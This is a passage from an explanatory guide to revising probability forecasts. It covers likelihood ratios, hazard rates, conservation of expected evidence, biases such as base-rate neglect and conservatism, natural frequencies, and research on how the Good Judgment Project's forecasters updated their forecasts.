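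The forecaster can repeat the calculation with different inputs to see which ones matter. Ratios of 2 and 4 give 31% and 47%. If the ratio stays at 3 and the starting probability varies from 12% to 24%, as the base rates in the earlier table do, the result ranges from 29% to 49%. The choice of reference class therefore matters at least as much here as the strength of the threat, and a long study of past threats would not settle the forecast. The forecaster can still enter 40%, but should not insist that it is better than 35%.

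Critics of the CIA's experiments objected that analysts would never agree on exact ratios. According to Zlotnick, the reply was that analysts disagree just as much without numbers, only less openly. Schweitzer found that analysts could often use the numbers to trace a dispute to the meaning of particular items, though he warned that people read too much precision into them. These are good reasons to write ratios down, but they do not show that the ratios were right. Schweitzer's group correctly forecast no hostilities in the periods it studied, so those periods did not test whether its method could warn of a war.

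The two questions don't work well for some evidence. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. A president is more likely to issue such a warning if missiles are on their way, so an analyst who applied the questions mechanically would raise the probability. But Kennedy hoped the warning would stop the missiles. In such cases, Zlotnick suggests assuming even odds before the news and estimating what the odds would be after it. Even odds equal 1, so the new odds equal the likelihood ratio. A forecaster who would go from 50% to 75% on hearing of the coalition threat is using a ratio of 3, and one who would go from 50% to 40% after Kennedy's warning is using 0.67.

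The method also works when a forecaster can't put a figure on how common the evidence is. Its drawback, as Zlotnick admits, is that the analyst again judges the conclusion instead of the evidence.

If even that is too hard, a rough adjustment in the right direction is usually better than none. *Update Yourself Incrementally*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends shifting a little with each piece of evidence, including evidence against a favoured view. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises 18% to 21%, a ratio of 2 raises it to 31%, and a ratio of 10 raises it to 69%. Unaided adjustments are likely to be too big for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found.

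### When nothing happens

Suppose the first week had passed without a threat. Among prime ministers who lose office within the year, 70% get through the first week without one, as do 90% of those who stay in office. The ratio is 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78, and the forecast would have fallen from 18% to 15%. The less likely the forecaster is to hear of a threat, the less a quiet week should change the forecast. If only half of all threats become public, the ratio is 0.85 / 0.95 and the forecast falls only to 16%.

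The absence of an event is easy to miss, because news reports are mostly about things that happened. Schweitzer compares the problem to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did not bark. When the list of items seemed to need it, his group also asked how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only these events would occur and be seen.

Biased sources call for a similar comparison. An opposition spokesman will always have reasons why the government will fall. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the AI researcher Abram Demski advises working out how persuasive such a case would normally be, given that the speaker picked the evidence, and updating on how the actual case differs from that. If the spokesman's case is weaker than usual, the forecast probability that the government will fall should go down, even though all his evidence supports a fall.

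The prime minister's survival is evidence too. The simplest way to allow for it is to assume a constant *hazard rate*, the rate at which an event occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. After the coalition threat, the prime minister has a 60% chance of lasting the year. With a constant hazard, the chance of getting through each half must be the square root of 0.60, or 77.5%, because the two halves multiply to 60%. At mid-year, if the prime minister is still there, the forecast is therefore 22.5%. In general, if p is the forecast at the start:

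forecast now = 1 − (1 − p)^(fraction of time remaining)

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The 40% chance of leaving consists of 22.5 percentage points in the first half of the year and 17.5 in the second. So 44% of the prime ministers who will lose office during the year are still in office at mid-year, as are all of those who won't, which makes the likelihood ratio 0.44. Multiplying the original odds of 0.67 by 0.44 gives odds of 0.29, or a probability of 22.5%. A forecaster who has made this adjustment should not lower the forecast again just because the prime minister has proved to be a survivor.

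Later evidence multiplies the reduced odds. If a new threat arrives on 1 July and such threats are three times as common among prime ministers who leave in the second half of the year as among those who stay, the odds triple and the forecast rises from 22.5% to 47%.

The decline applies only to questions with a fixed end date. Schweitzer's group asked about hostilities within the next 30 days and moved the window forward with each report, so a full 30 days always remained. Because old evidence was about earlier windows, they dropped it and recalculated from the original starting probabilities using only a fixed span of recent evidence.

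### When the hazard is not constant

Prime ministers rarely face the same risk every week. Suppose a budget vote at the end of October has a 30% chance of bringing the government down, and the remaining risk is spread evenly over the year. The forecast on 1 January is still 40%, but it then changes differently over the year. The table also includes a prime minister who has a 40% chance of leaving, with every date equally likely if they do.

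| Date, with the prime minister still in office | Constant hazard | Every date equally likely | Budget vote at the end of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 April | 31.8% | 33.3% | 37.6% |
| 1 July | 22.5% | 25.0% | 35.2% |
| 1 October | 12.0% | 14.3% | 32.6% |
| 1 December | 4.2% | 5.3% | 1.3% |

A forecaster who used the constant-hazard formula without checking the parliamentary calendar would have given 12% on 1 October, when the right figure was 33%. Elections, court rulings and ultimatums with an expiry date also concentrate risk around a known day. Most of the risk remains until that day, then disappears once the day passes without the event.

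The middle column differs less from the constant hazard, but its logic is less intuitive. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) describe a tourist at a bus stop at 11.30 at night. There is a 60% chance that the route is still running, in which case a bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. If no bus has come by 11.55, the tourist is right to be less hopeful overall but to watch the road more closely, because the chance that a bus will come at all has dropped from 60% to 20%, while the chance of one in the next five minutes has doubled from 10% to 20%.

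Likewise, if a prime minister's troubles are building up, the risk of leaving in any given week may rise all year while the chance of leaving by 31 December falls. When a forecaster knows from the start how the risk will change, the passage of time can lower a fixed-deadline forecast or leave it level, but only news, such as evidence that the troubles are worse than expected, can raise it.

Evidence also goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick points out that governments change their minds, so these assurances became weaker evidence each month, however strong they were at first. An analyst can either decide, when evidence arrives, how quickly to reduce its weight, or review old evidence from time to time.

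The constant-hazard formula treats the coalition threat as equally dangerous all year. But if partners who mean to leave usually do so within three months, a threat that has not been carried out by July should add little to the forecast. Without the threat, the forecast would have fallen from 18% in January to 9% at mid-year. The right figure for July is therefore between 9% and 22.5%, and past coalition disputes are the best guide to where in that range it falls.

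### How much a forecast should be expected to move

In January, the forecaster is at 40% and expects, with 77.5% confidence, to be at 22.5% by July. It may seem irrational to wait. But there is also a 22.5% chance that the prime minister will have gone by then, which would take the forecast to 100%, and the two possibilities balance:

0.225 × 100% + 0.775 × 22.5% = 40%

Moving to 22.5% straight away would worsen the expected Brier score for that day from 0.48 to 0.54.

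This balance is a general result of probability theory, which mathematicians call the law of total expectation and which is known online as *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The average of a forecaster's possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the present forecast. This also held in the first week of January, when there was a 13.6% chance of a threat, which would raise the forecast to about 40%, and an 86.4% chance of no threat, which would lower it to about 15%. The weighted average is 18%.

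The rule does catch some mistakes. A forecaster is inconsistent if they are at 18% today but see an even chance of being at 40% or more next month, because the average of next month's possible forecasts is then at least 20%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this problem in a 2023 essay about people who became much more worried about AI after the release of GPT-4. Their reaction made sense if the model surprised them. But people who expect the next model to worry them more, on balance, should be more worried now.

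The MIT philosopher Kevin Dorst disputes the rule. He argues that rational people can sometimes predict which way their beliefs will move on average, and he applies the idea to political polarization. His claim goes further than saying that a forecast can have a likely direction, which standard probability theory already allows. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view against him.

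Much of the online argument has been about that simpler point. Some people see a forecast move in the same direction month after month and conclude that the forecaster should have "updated all the way" at the start. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* replies that steady drift is reasonable when a small, likely change in one direction offsets a large, unlikely one in the other. Demski gives the extreme example of a universal law that someone already mostly believes. Each day without a counterexample makes the law slightly more probable, while a single counterexample would disprove it.

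This does not require a deadline. Suppose a forecaster is at 80%, and a poll due next week has a 70% chance of being favourable if the event is going to happen and a 30% chance if it is not. There is a 62% chance that the poll will be favourable and raise the forecast to 90%, and a 38% chance that it will be unfavourable and lower it to 63%. The forecast is therefore more likely to rise than fall, but a fall would be larger.

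Drift can still be a sign of error, but the forecaster may be updating too much rather than too slowly. One comment on the same essay gives the example of hearing that one person after another has come to believe something, without learning why. If they all rely on the same evidence, a listener who updates on each conversion may already have gone too far, and should lower the probability rather than raise it further.

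Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* estimates how much a forecast should move in total. It considers someone with a 50% probability of an AI catastrophe who moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until reaching 0% or 100%. If the current forecast always equals the average of the forecasts the person might hold later, the squared changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. This is 0.25 when p is 50%. Each one-point step contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, so the person should expect 2,500 steps, or nearly five a week if they are spread evenly over ten years.

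The expected number of changes depends heavily on their size. Another forum member, Lawrence, pointed out that it is only 25 with ten-point changes. He also described a forecaster who thinks a catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the next ten years and gets no other evidence. That forecaster's probability typically changes by about a tenth of a point a week, with a large change only if the catastrophe happens. For the invented prime minister at 40%, p(1 − p) is 0.24, which could come from 2,400 one-point changes, from 24 ten-point changes, or mostly from one sudden resignation.

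One reader used the calculation to check his own updating. His probability had been moving by five points every one to three weeks, while the formula allows about 100 such moves in ten years, or ten a year, so he concluded that he was updating too much. He may have been, but news comes in bursts, so a few busy weeks aren't enough to tell. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the same relationship into a formal test for a longer record.

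Kwa and Lawrence ended up agreeing on most of this. Frequent one-point changes are consistent with rational forecasting under many, but not all, reasonable assumptions. They advised against trying to make a one-point change every week, because thinking about the question works better than worrying about the number of updates.

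## Errors people make when they revise

Few people multiply odds in their heads, and the errors they make instead seem to contradict each other. In one error, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*, people give too little weight to what they knew before the new evidence came. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, raising the share of engineers from 30% to 70% should have multiplied the odds in people's answers by 5.4, but it multiplied them by only about 1.2.

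The order in which people read the information affects their answers. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) describes a 1990 repetition of the experiment in which people who read the shares before the description averaged 53% in both groups. People who read the description first averaged 57% in one group and 39% in the other, so the odds in the first group were about twice those in the second.

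People make the same error without a vivid character sketch. In another problem, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. The probability that it was green is only 41%, because mistaken sightings of the many blue cabs outnumber correct sightings of the few green ones. The most common answer, given by 36% of people, was 80%, the witness's accuracy.

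Edwards found the opposite error, *conservatism*, in which people move in the right direction but not far enough. Benjamin (2018) quotes one of Edwards's examples in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. Most people put the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%. The likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so the right answer is 97%.

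Both errors turned up in a single experiment that the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky published in 1992. People had to judge whether a spun coin was one that lands heads 60% of the time or one that lands heads 40% of the time. The researchers varied the starting probability and the number of heads in ten spins. Seven heads has a likelihood ratio of about 5, and these were the results:

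| Starting probability of the 60% coin | Bayes's rule after seven heads | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 60% |
| 50% | 84% | 70% |
| 90% | 98% | 85% |

People who started at 10% revised much too far, and people who started at 50% didn't revise far enough. In the last row, the evidence favoured the coin that was already likely, yet the median answer was lower than the starting probability. When five of the ten spins came up heads, which is no evidence either way, people who started at 90% gave a median answer of 60%.

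One formula can describe all of this:

new odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (old odds)^d

Under Bayes's rule, c (the weight people give the evidence) and d (the weight they give what they knew before) are both 1. A value below 1 means too little weight. Benjamin reviewed experiments with urns, coins and cards going back to the 1960s and found that both are usually below 1. When people saw a single draw, c averaged 0.70, and in experiments where they answered only once, d was about 0.61. In eight experiments where people answered after each of several samples, c averaged 0.53 and d averaged 0.88.

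In the example of the invented prime minister, the same two errors can leave the forecast too high or too low. The coalition threat, with its ratio of 3, should raise the forecast from 18% to 40%. It rises to 46% if c is 0.70 and d is 0.61, but only to 32% if c is 0.53 and d is 0.88. Underweighting the original 18% pulls the revised forecast up towards 50%, while underweighting the threat holds it down, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. Base-rate neglect and conservatism are therefore compatible, and one person can show both at once.

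### When old beliefs lose weight

Benjamin and colleagues worked out what happens to a person who neglects old beliefs again and again. To isolate the effect, their model assumes that the person reads the evidence correctly, so c is 1. They call the other exponent α:

new odds = likelihood ratio × (old odds)^α

A Bayesian has an α of 1, and someone who ignores the past completely has an α of 0. The important assumption is that each new forecast becomes the old belief at the next update, so when α is below 1, everything in that forecast loses weight again.

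Suppose α is 0.5, so the person takes the square root of the old odds before applying each new signal. The person starts at even odds and receives an endless series of signals, each with a ratio of 3. The first signal takes both this person and a Bayesian to 75%. After the second, the Bayesian is at 90% and the other person is at 84%. After five, they are at 99.6% and 89%. The Bayesian keeps approaching certainty, but the other person never passes 90%, the level the Bayesian reached after two signals. At 90% the odds are 9, the square root of 9 is 3, and multiplying by the next signal's ratio of 3 brings the odds back to 9.

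Early evidence loses weight because every later update shrinks its effect. With α at 0.5, a report that had a ratio of 10 when it arrived counts as 3.2 after one more update, 1.8 after two and 1.3 after three. The person may remember the report well and still give it almost no weight.

Underweighting the prior makes the order of the news matter. Suppose a forecaster at even odds gets two reports, one with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of an event and one with a likelihood ratio of 3 against it. Bayes' rule gives 75% in either order. With α at 0.5, the forecaster takes the square root of the current odds before applying each ratio, and ends at 50% if the unfavourable report comes last and at 84% if it comes first.

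A sports fan with this habit will seem to believe in winning streaks, because they expect a win after a few wins and a loss after a few losses. But the fan may be quite sure that form does not carry over from game to game, and simply keep changing their mind about whether the team is good. Benjamin and colleagues suggest telling these explanations apart by asking about the rest of the season, since a fan who has decided that the team is good will expect it to do well for months.

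Updating more often can make forecasts worse for someone who underweights their prior. Ten independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of 6.2, which should raise a forecast from 50% to 86%. Someone who raises their prior odds to the power α = 0.5 still reaches 86% if they update once on all ten signals, because even odds are unaffected by the exponent. If they update after each signal, they end at 59%, because each update also discounts the earlier signals, which are now part of the prior.

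Weak news can move the forecast in the wrong direction. A quiet first week should lower the prime minister's chance of losing office from 18% to 15%. With α at 0.5, the forecast rises to 27% instead, because taking the square root of the old odds raises it by more than the news lowers it. A report with no information would raise the forecast from 18% to 32%.

The result also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Suppose the forecaster gives resignation and removal a 9% chance each, and takes the square root of every outcome's probability before rescaling them to total 100%. The same empty report then raises the total chance of leaving office from 18% to 40%.

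It is less clear how much of this happens outside the model. In one experiment, samples that contained no information pulled people's answers towards the middle, as the model predicts, but a close replication did not find this. An α of 0.5 is also lower than the average of 0.88 from the experiments with repeated answers. With α at 0.88, the ceiling for signals with a ratio of 3 is above 99.9%, so high that it hardly matters. For signals with a ratio of 1.2, the ceiling is still only 82%, and someone who does not expect it may keep paying for evidence without ever becoming sure enough to act.

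Forecasters who save up news and update once avoid repeatedly discounting their old forecast, but they may then react too little to the combined news. Augenblick and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that people react less to several signals together than to one signal of the same total strength.

### When the world itself may have changed

Giving old evidence less weight is sensible if the situation may have changed since it arrived. The person in the α model discounts old evidence each time news comes in, however stable the situation is, so that evidence loses more weight after ten trivial reports in a week than after ten months without news.

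In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu tested how well people allow for change. Participants watched red and blue balls being drawn from one urn, knowing that the draws might switch to another. They were told how likely a switch was and how different the urns were, and they estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They reacted too much when switches were rare and each ball gave little information about which urn it came from, and too little when switches were common and the balls were informative.

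Massey and Wu called this *system neglect*, meaning that people focus on the signals and give too little weight to the system that produces them. For example, if a government has a 2% chance of entering a crisis in a given month, a sign of crisis with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to about 6%. If the chance is 20%, the same sign raises it to 43%. Someone who responds to bad headlines in much the same way everywhere will raise too many alarms about stable governments and too few about unstable ones.

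### Weak and strong evidence

In a 2025 paper, Augenblick and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for much of the conflict. People usually know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Because they know their estimate is rough, they adjust it towards the strength of typical news, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

Their first experiment used two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer drew one card from a randomly chosen deck, and 500 people gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the answer hard to calculate. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence by changing the proportions of the suits, with likelihood ratios from about 1.02 to about 20.

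Almost everyone revised in the right direction, but they treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong (measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio). They overreacted to likelihood ratios below about 1.8 and underreacted to higher ones. According to the researchers' fitted curve, people treat a ratio of 1.05 as 1.09, a ratio of 3 as 2.6 and a ratio of 10 as about 5.

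This helps to explain why Edwards and his successors kept finding conservatism. Earlier experiments of this kind with a single draw never used a ratio below 1.5, so researchers had hardly looked at the range where people overreact. Phillips and Edwards had seen conservatism shrink as items became less informative, and with even less informative items, people overreacted.

A second experiment with another 500 people changed the starting probability to a third or a quarter in some rounds. The same pattern appeared, with the change at a ratio of about 2.1. Base-rate neglect was mild, with a weight of 0.94 to 0.98 on the starting probability, compared with 0.61 in Benjamin's review. The size of α evidently depends a lot on the task, so a single laboratory figure is not a reliable basis for correcting a forecast.

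Both experiments resemble a mathematics exam, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to forecast professional games. The fans saw the score gap, the time left and which side had the ball in a game between two unnamed teams, along with one team's estimated chance of winning. They then revised that estimate as players made or missed shots. The researchers took the correct answers from a calculator based on past games. The fans gave first-quarter baskets, which are weak evidence about who will win, about 1.6 times the proper weight. They gave fourth-quarter baskets less than two-thirds of the proper weight.

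People with more practice at the card task made smaller errors, as did those who scored better on a short test of careful thinking. That fits the theory, because people with a more precise sense of a signal's strength have less reason to fall back on a typical value.

The researchers then studied markets, where nobody knows the right probability. They used the rule for how much a rational forecast should move in total, which also holds for any part of the period. On average, *movement*, the sum of squared changes, should equal the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p). A price that goes from 50% to 53% and back adds 0.0018 to movement without reducing uncertainty. One such case doesn't show that prices overreact, but if movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average across thousands of cases, prices are reacting too much.

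The betting data came from Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other, and covered over 5 million prices from about 260,000 games in five sports. Prices moved too much early in games, when most events are weak evidence of the final result, and usually too little near the end. In basketball, the shift from too much movement to too little came around the end of the third quarter, close to where it came in the experiment with fans.

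Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gave a similar result. Their prices imply probabilities for where the index will be on a fixed date. Across 955 dates between 1996 and 2018, those probabilities moved too much until about ten trading days before the date. After that, their movement was no greater than the fall in uncertainty.

The market evidence is less direct than the experimental evidence. The researchers used time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news, and base-rate neglect can also cause excess movement. Prices reflect the bets of active traders, who may not think like the average person. But the same reversal appeared in card games, basketball forecasts and two kinds of market, so the peculiarities of any one setting are unlikely to explain it.

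A question about whether a prime minister will last the year has the same structure as these bets. Most news in January is weak evidence about whether the prime minister will still be in office at the end of December, so a forecaster should be suspicious of large revisions based on minor stories early in the year. The forecaster should be just as suspicious of a small revision after a decisive event in December.

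Eye-catching news does not always cause overreaction. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) finds no systematic overreaction in live prediction markets to three-point shots, lead changes or big scoring runs. Traders seemed to notice these events faster than duller ones. How fully the price then adjusted depended on *liquidity*, meaning how easily people could trade without moving the price.

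### Strength, weight and other features

A signal's strength can depend on several things, and people give some of them more weight than others. Kahneman and Tversky showed this in 1972 by asking people about two large decks of cards. In the first deck, two-thirds of the cards carry one mark, and in the second, two-thirds carry a different mark. Someone draws cards from one of the decks and gets twice as many with the first mark as with the second. If four cards have the first mark and two have the second, the probability that they came from the first deck is 80%. With eight and four it is 94%, and with 40 and 20 it is 99.9999%. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%, so they hardly changed with the number of cards drawn.

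Griffin and Tversky called the lopsidedness of a sample its *strength* and the size of the sample its *weight*. They estimated how much each affected people's answers, on a scale where Bayes's rule gives both a value of 1, and found 0.81 for strength and 0.31 for weight. Doubling the sample size therefore raised the logarithm of people's odds by 24%, instead of the 100% that Bayes's rule requires.

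Benjamin could not reproduce those two figures from the published data, but his own calculation led to the same conclusion. Across the wider set of experiments he reviewed, the figures were 0.85 for strength and 0.41 for weight. In another study, over two-thirds of people thought that 8 heads and 2 tails, the more lopsided sample, was better evidence of a coin biased towards heads than 70 heads and 30 tails, although the larger sample is far better evidence.

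A furious quotation from one minister has strength but little weight as evidence. A long record of how coalition disputes ended has more weight, but its figures may look unremarkable. The research suggests that forecasters will revise too much in response to the quotation and too little in response to the record.

Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, extend this idea to signals with several features. If people neglect only one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as in the card experiments. If they neglect several, being insensitive to one can make them too sensitive to another, and they may overreact to both weak and strong signals. *Huge If True* (2026) argues that for company earnings, the size of the surprise also matters, so investors can overreact and underreact within the same setting.

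The number of possible answers also affects how much people revise. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, showed people one ball from a bag chosen at random and varied the number of bags it might have come from. With two bags, people generally underreacted. With three, most overreacted, and the overreaction kept growing up to eleven bags. They argue that people cannot keep many possibilities in mind, so they concentrate on the one that best fits what they have just seen. After seeing a red ball, people focus on the bag with the most red balls and pay too little attention to bags with intermediate numbers of them.

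If that carries over to real questions, a forecaster who spreads probabilities over six ranges for an election result may overreact to a poll more than one who answers a yes-or-no question about the winner. Signal strength explains much of the error, but not all of it. Ba and colleagues also found that people overreacted to surprising evidence and underreacted to evidence they expected, even with two bags. In Griffin and Tversky's coin experiment, people's answers likewise overshot when they started from 10% and fell short when they started from 90%.

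### Experts who stood by their theories

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reports that some of the political experts in his early tournaments were too slow to abandon old beliefs, whereas base-rate neglect implies that people abandon them too easily. He asked each expert how likely their own view of a country's politics was to be correct, and how likely a particular outcome was if that view was correct and if a rival view was. Those answers fix a likelihood ratio, so the experts had said in advance how much the outcome should change their minds.

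Suppose an expert is 70% sure of a theory and gives an outcome an 80% chance if the theory is right and a 40% chance if a rival theory is right instead. If the outcome does not happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, or one-third, and the expert's confidence should fall to 44%.

Experts whose predictions failed moved much less than that. The foxes, who drew on many ideas, moved about 59% of the distance their own earlier answers required, and the hedgehogs, who relied on one big theory, moved about 19%. In the example, a typical fox would end at 55% and a typical hedgehog at 65%.

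Some of the experts argued that the predicted event had almost happened or would still happen later. Others blamed an unforeseeable shock, or said they had made the right mistake because overestimating a danger was safer than underestimating it. Any of these arguments could be true in a given case. But an expert who thought a shock or a delay was likely should have allowed for it in the original probabilities. Experts also rarely use such arguments to explain away a success.

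Conservatism could partly explain why the experts revised too little, since people with no stake in the answer also revise too little. It does not easily explain why hedgehogs revised so much less than foxes. Pride in their theories and fear for their reputations are plausible causes, but Tetlock did not assign experts to be hedgehogs or foxes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Laboratory evidence on motivated updating is also more mixed than many accounts suggest. Psychologists have found almost unanimously that people revise more after good news than after bad. Benjamin concludes that the results of economists' experiments are less clear, and he is unsure when the asymmetry exists.

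Experts may cling to beliefs that laboratory subjects would drop. Subjects are told a base rate, such as the share of engineers in a group, a minute before the question, whereas an expert may have spent twenty years on a theory. Augenblick and colleagues similarly note that telling people to start at 80% may not have the same effect as their believing 80% from experience. Forecasters may therefore give too little weight to a base rate they have just looked up and too much to an opinion they have long held. Writing down the likelihood ratio before the news arrives, as Tetlock's experts did, at least makes the second error visible.

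### Doing the calculation with counts

Doctors routinely revise probabilities, but many do it badly on written problems. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes back positive in 5% of healthy people. They asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. The correct answer is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%.

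In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan and colleagues (2021) gave clinical cases to 553 practitioners. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, when the evidence supported 3% to 9%. They also tended to overestimate the chance of disease before any test, so better arithmetic alone would not have fully corrected their estimates.

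It can help to replace percentages with *natural frequencies*, which are counts from one imaginary group. Given "a 0.8% prevalence, a 90% detection rate and a 7% false-positive rate", the reader has to work out how common each kind of positive result is. In natural frequencies, the same information is that 8 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, 7 of those 8 test positive, and about 70 of the other 992 also test positive. So 7 of the 77 women with a positive result, or 9%, have cancer.

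The counts include the base rate because the groups keep their true sizes. Starting with 100 sick and 100 healthy people would leave it out.

The method works equally well for the prime minister. Suppose there are 1,000 prime ministers like this one, of whom 180 will lose office within the year and 820 will not. Of the 180, 54 (30%) face an early coalition threat, as do 82 (10%) of the 820. So 136 face a threat and 54 of them will lose office, which is about 40%, the same answer as the odds gave. The counts also make it easy to see why survival is still more likely, since 82 of the 136 stay in office.

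Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage compared percentages with natural frequencies in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). People reached the right answer by a sound method in 16% of problems with percentages and 46% of the same problems with natural frequencies. In their 1998 study of 48 doctors, the figures for diagnostic problems were 10% and 46%.

Later studies have found smaller gains. *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined results from 35 articles. About 4% of people solved the problems when they were stated in percentages. With natural frequencies, the figure rose to about 24%, so most people still got the answer wrong.

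Teaching people to convert percentages into natural frequencies seems to help more than just showing them the counts. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared a computer tutorial that taught this conversion with one that taught people to put percentages into Bayes's rule. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the frequency group improved more at first and kept more of the improvement in later tests.

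Extensive practice with feedback on each answer also reduces base-rate neglect but does not eliminate it, according to research that Benjamin and colleagues review. All these exercises supply the numbers, but a political forecaster has to estimate how many of the 820 survivors would have faced a threat. Forecasters are more likely to ask that question after they draw up the counts.

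## How often and how far to revise

In laboratory experiments, researchers know the right probability and can tell whether someone revised too far. Nobody knows the right probability that a real prime minister will resign, so researchers who study real forecasts compare people's updating habits with their scores across many questions. The largest such study, by Atanasov and colleagues, covers all four years of the Good Judgment Project. Its most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. This does not show that a forecaster who starts taking smaller steps will become more accurate, and the study contains evidence against that idea.

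The researchers followed 515 people who worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts, on 481 questions. They made an average of 2.0 forecasts per question, including the first, and changed their forecast by an average of 20 percentage points when they updated. The questions stayed open for 110 days on average, so a typical forecaster made one large revision in nearly four months. Superforecasters working in teams made 5.1 forecasts per question, still only about one every three weeks, and their average update was 11 points.

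A surprise can create a misleading link between large updates and poor accuracy. If a government that looked safe collapses, forecasters make large updates and also score badly for the days before the news. To avoid this, the researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. They also compared each score with other people's scores on the same question, so that choosing easy questions didn't make anyone look skilled.

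People's updating habits were stable. The correlation between the two halves was 0.98 for the number of forecasts per question, 0.79 for the size of updates and 0.75 for accuracy. People who made larger updates on one half tended to have worse Brier scores on the other (a correlation of 0.45), and people who updated more often tended to have better ones (−0.32).

The researchers then divided people at the median for each habit, which was 1.6 forecasts per question and 19 points per update:

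| Updating habit | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Lower is better for the Brier score and calibration error, and higher is better for discrimination. Each Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination, plus 0.583 for the uncertainty of the questions, which is the same for every group. The Brier scores of the best and worst groups differ by 0.140, and discrimination accounts for 0.119 of that. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates therefore did better mainly because they were better at separating the events that would happen from those that would not. This breakdown of the Brier score is only approximate for forecasts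 that people revise.

### Good first forecasts and later improvement

People who make small updates and people who update often both tend to be more accurate, but for different reasons. To separate these reasons, Atanasov and colleagues scored each person's first and last forecasts on a question. They measured accuracy in standard deviations, a unit for how widely scores on the same question are spread. People whose updates were one standard deviation smaller than average had first forecasts that were 0.12 better, but last forecasts that were only 0.04 better. Update frequency had no link with the accuracy of first forecasts, but people who updated one standard deviation more often had last forecasts that were 0.18 better.

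Small updates are thus mostly a sign of a good start. Suppose two forecasters agree, after a quiet first week, that the invented prime minister has a 15% chance of losing office within the year. If one started at 18% and the other at 60%, the first moves 3 points and the second 45. The second forecaster started badly but is right to make the large update. Moving only 3 points, to 57%, would give an expected Brier score of 0.61 for that day, compared with 0.26 at 15%.

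A later analysis of the same data supports this explanation. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, measured how close each person's first forecasts were to the crowd's. People who started close to the crowd also tended to make small updates. Once the researchers accounted for how close someone's first forecasts were, knowing the size of that person's updates added little to predictions of their accuracy, but knowing how often they updated still added some information.

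Forecasters who updated often started out no more accurate than others but improved more as a question went on. Part of the reason may be that they lowered their forecasts as deadlines approached. Timing mattered to the answer on 92% of the questions, as when a question asks whether something will happen by a given date. Most events did not happen, so lowering a forecast over time usually made it more accurate.

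The mix of questions also limits the finding about small updates. People who made smaller updates were clearly more accurate on the 73% of questions where timing mattered and the status quo held. On the rest, the link was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance, although only 165 people had answered enough of them to be included. The researchers think their results would hold in a tournament with more change, but they accept that sports or drug trials might be different because one result can transform the outlook.

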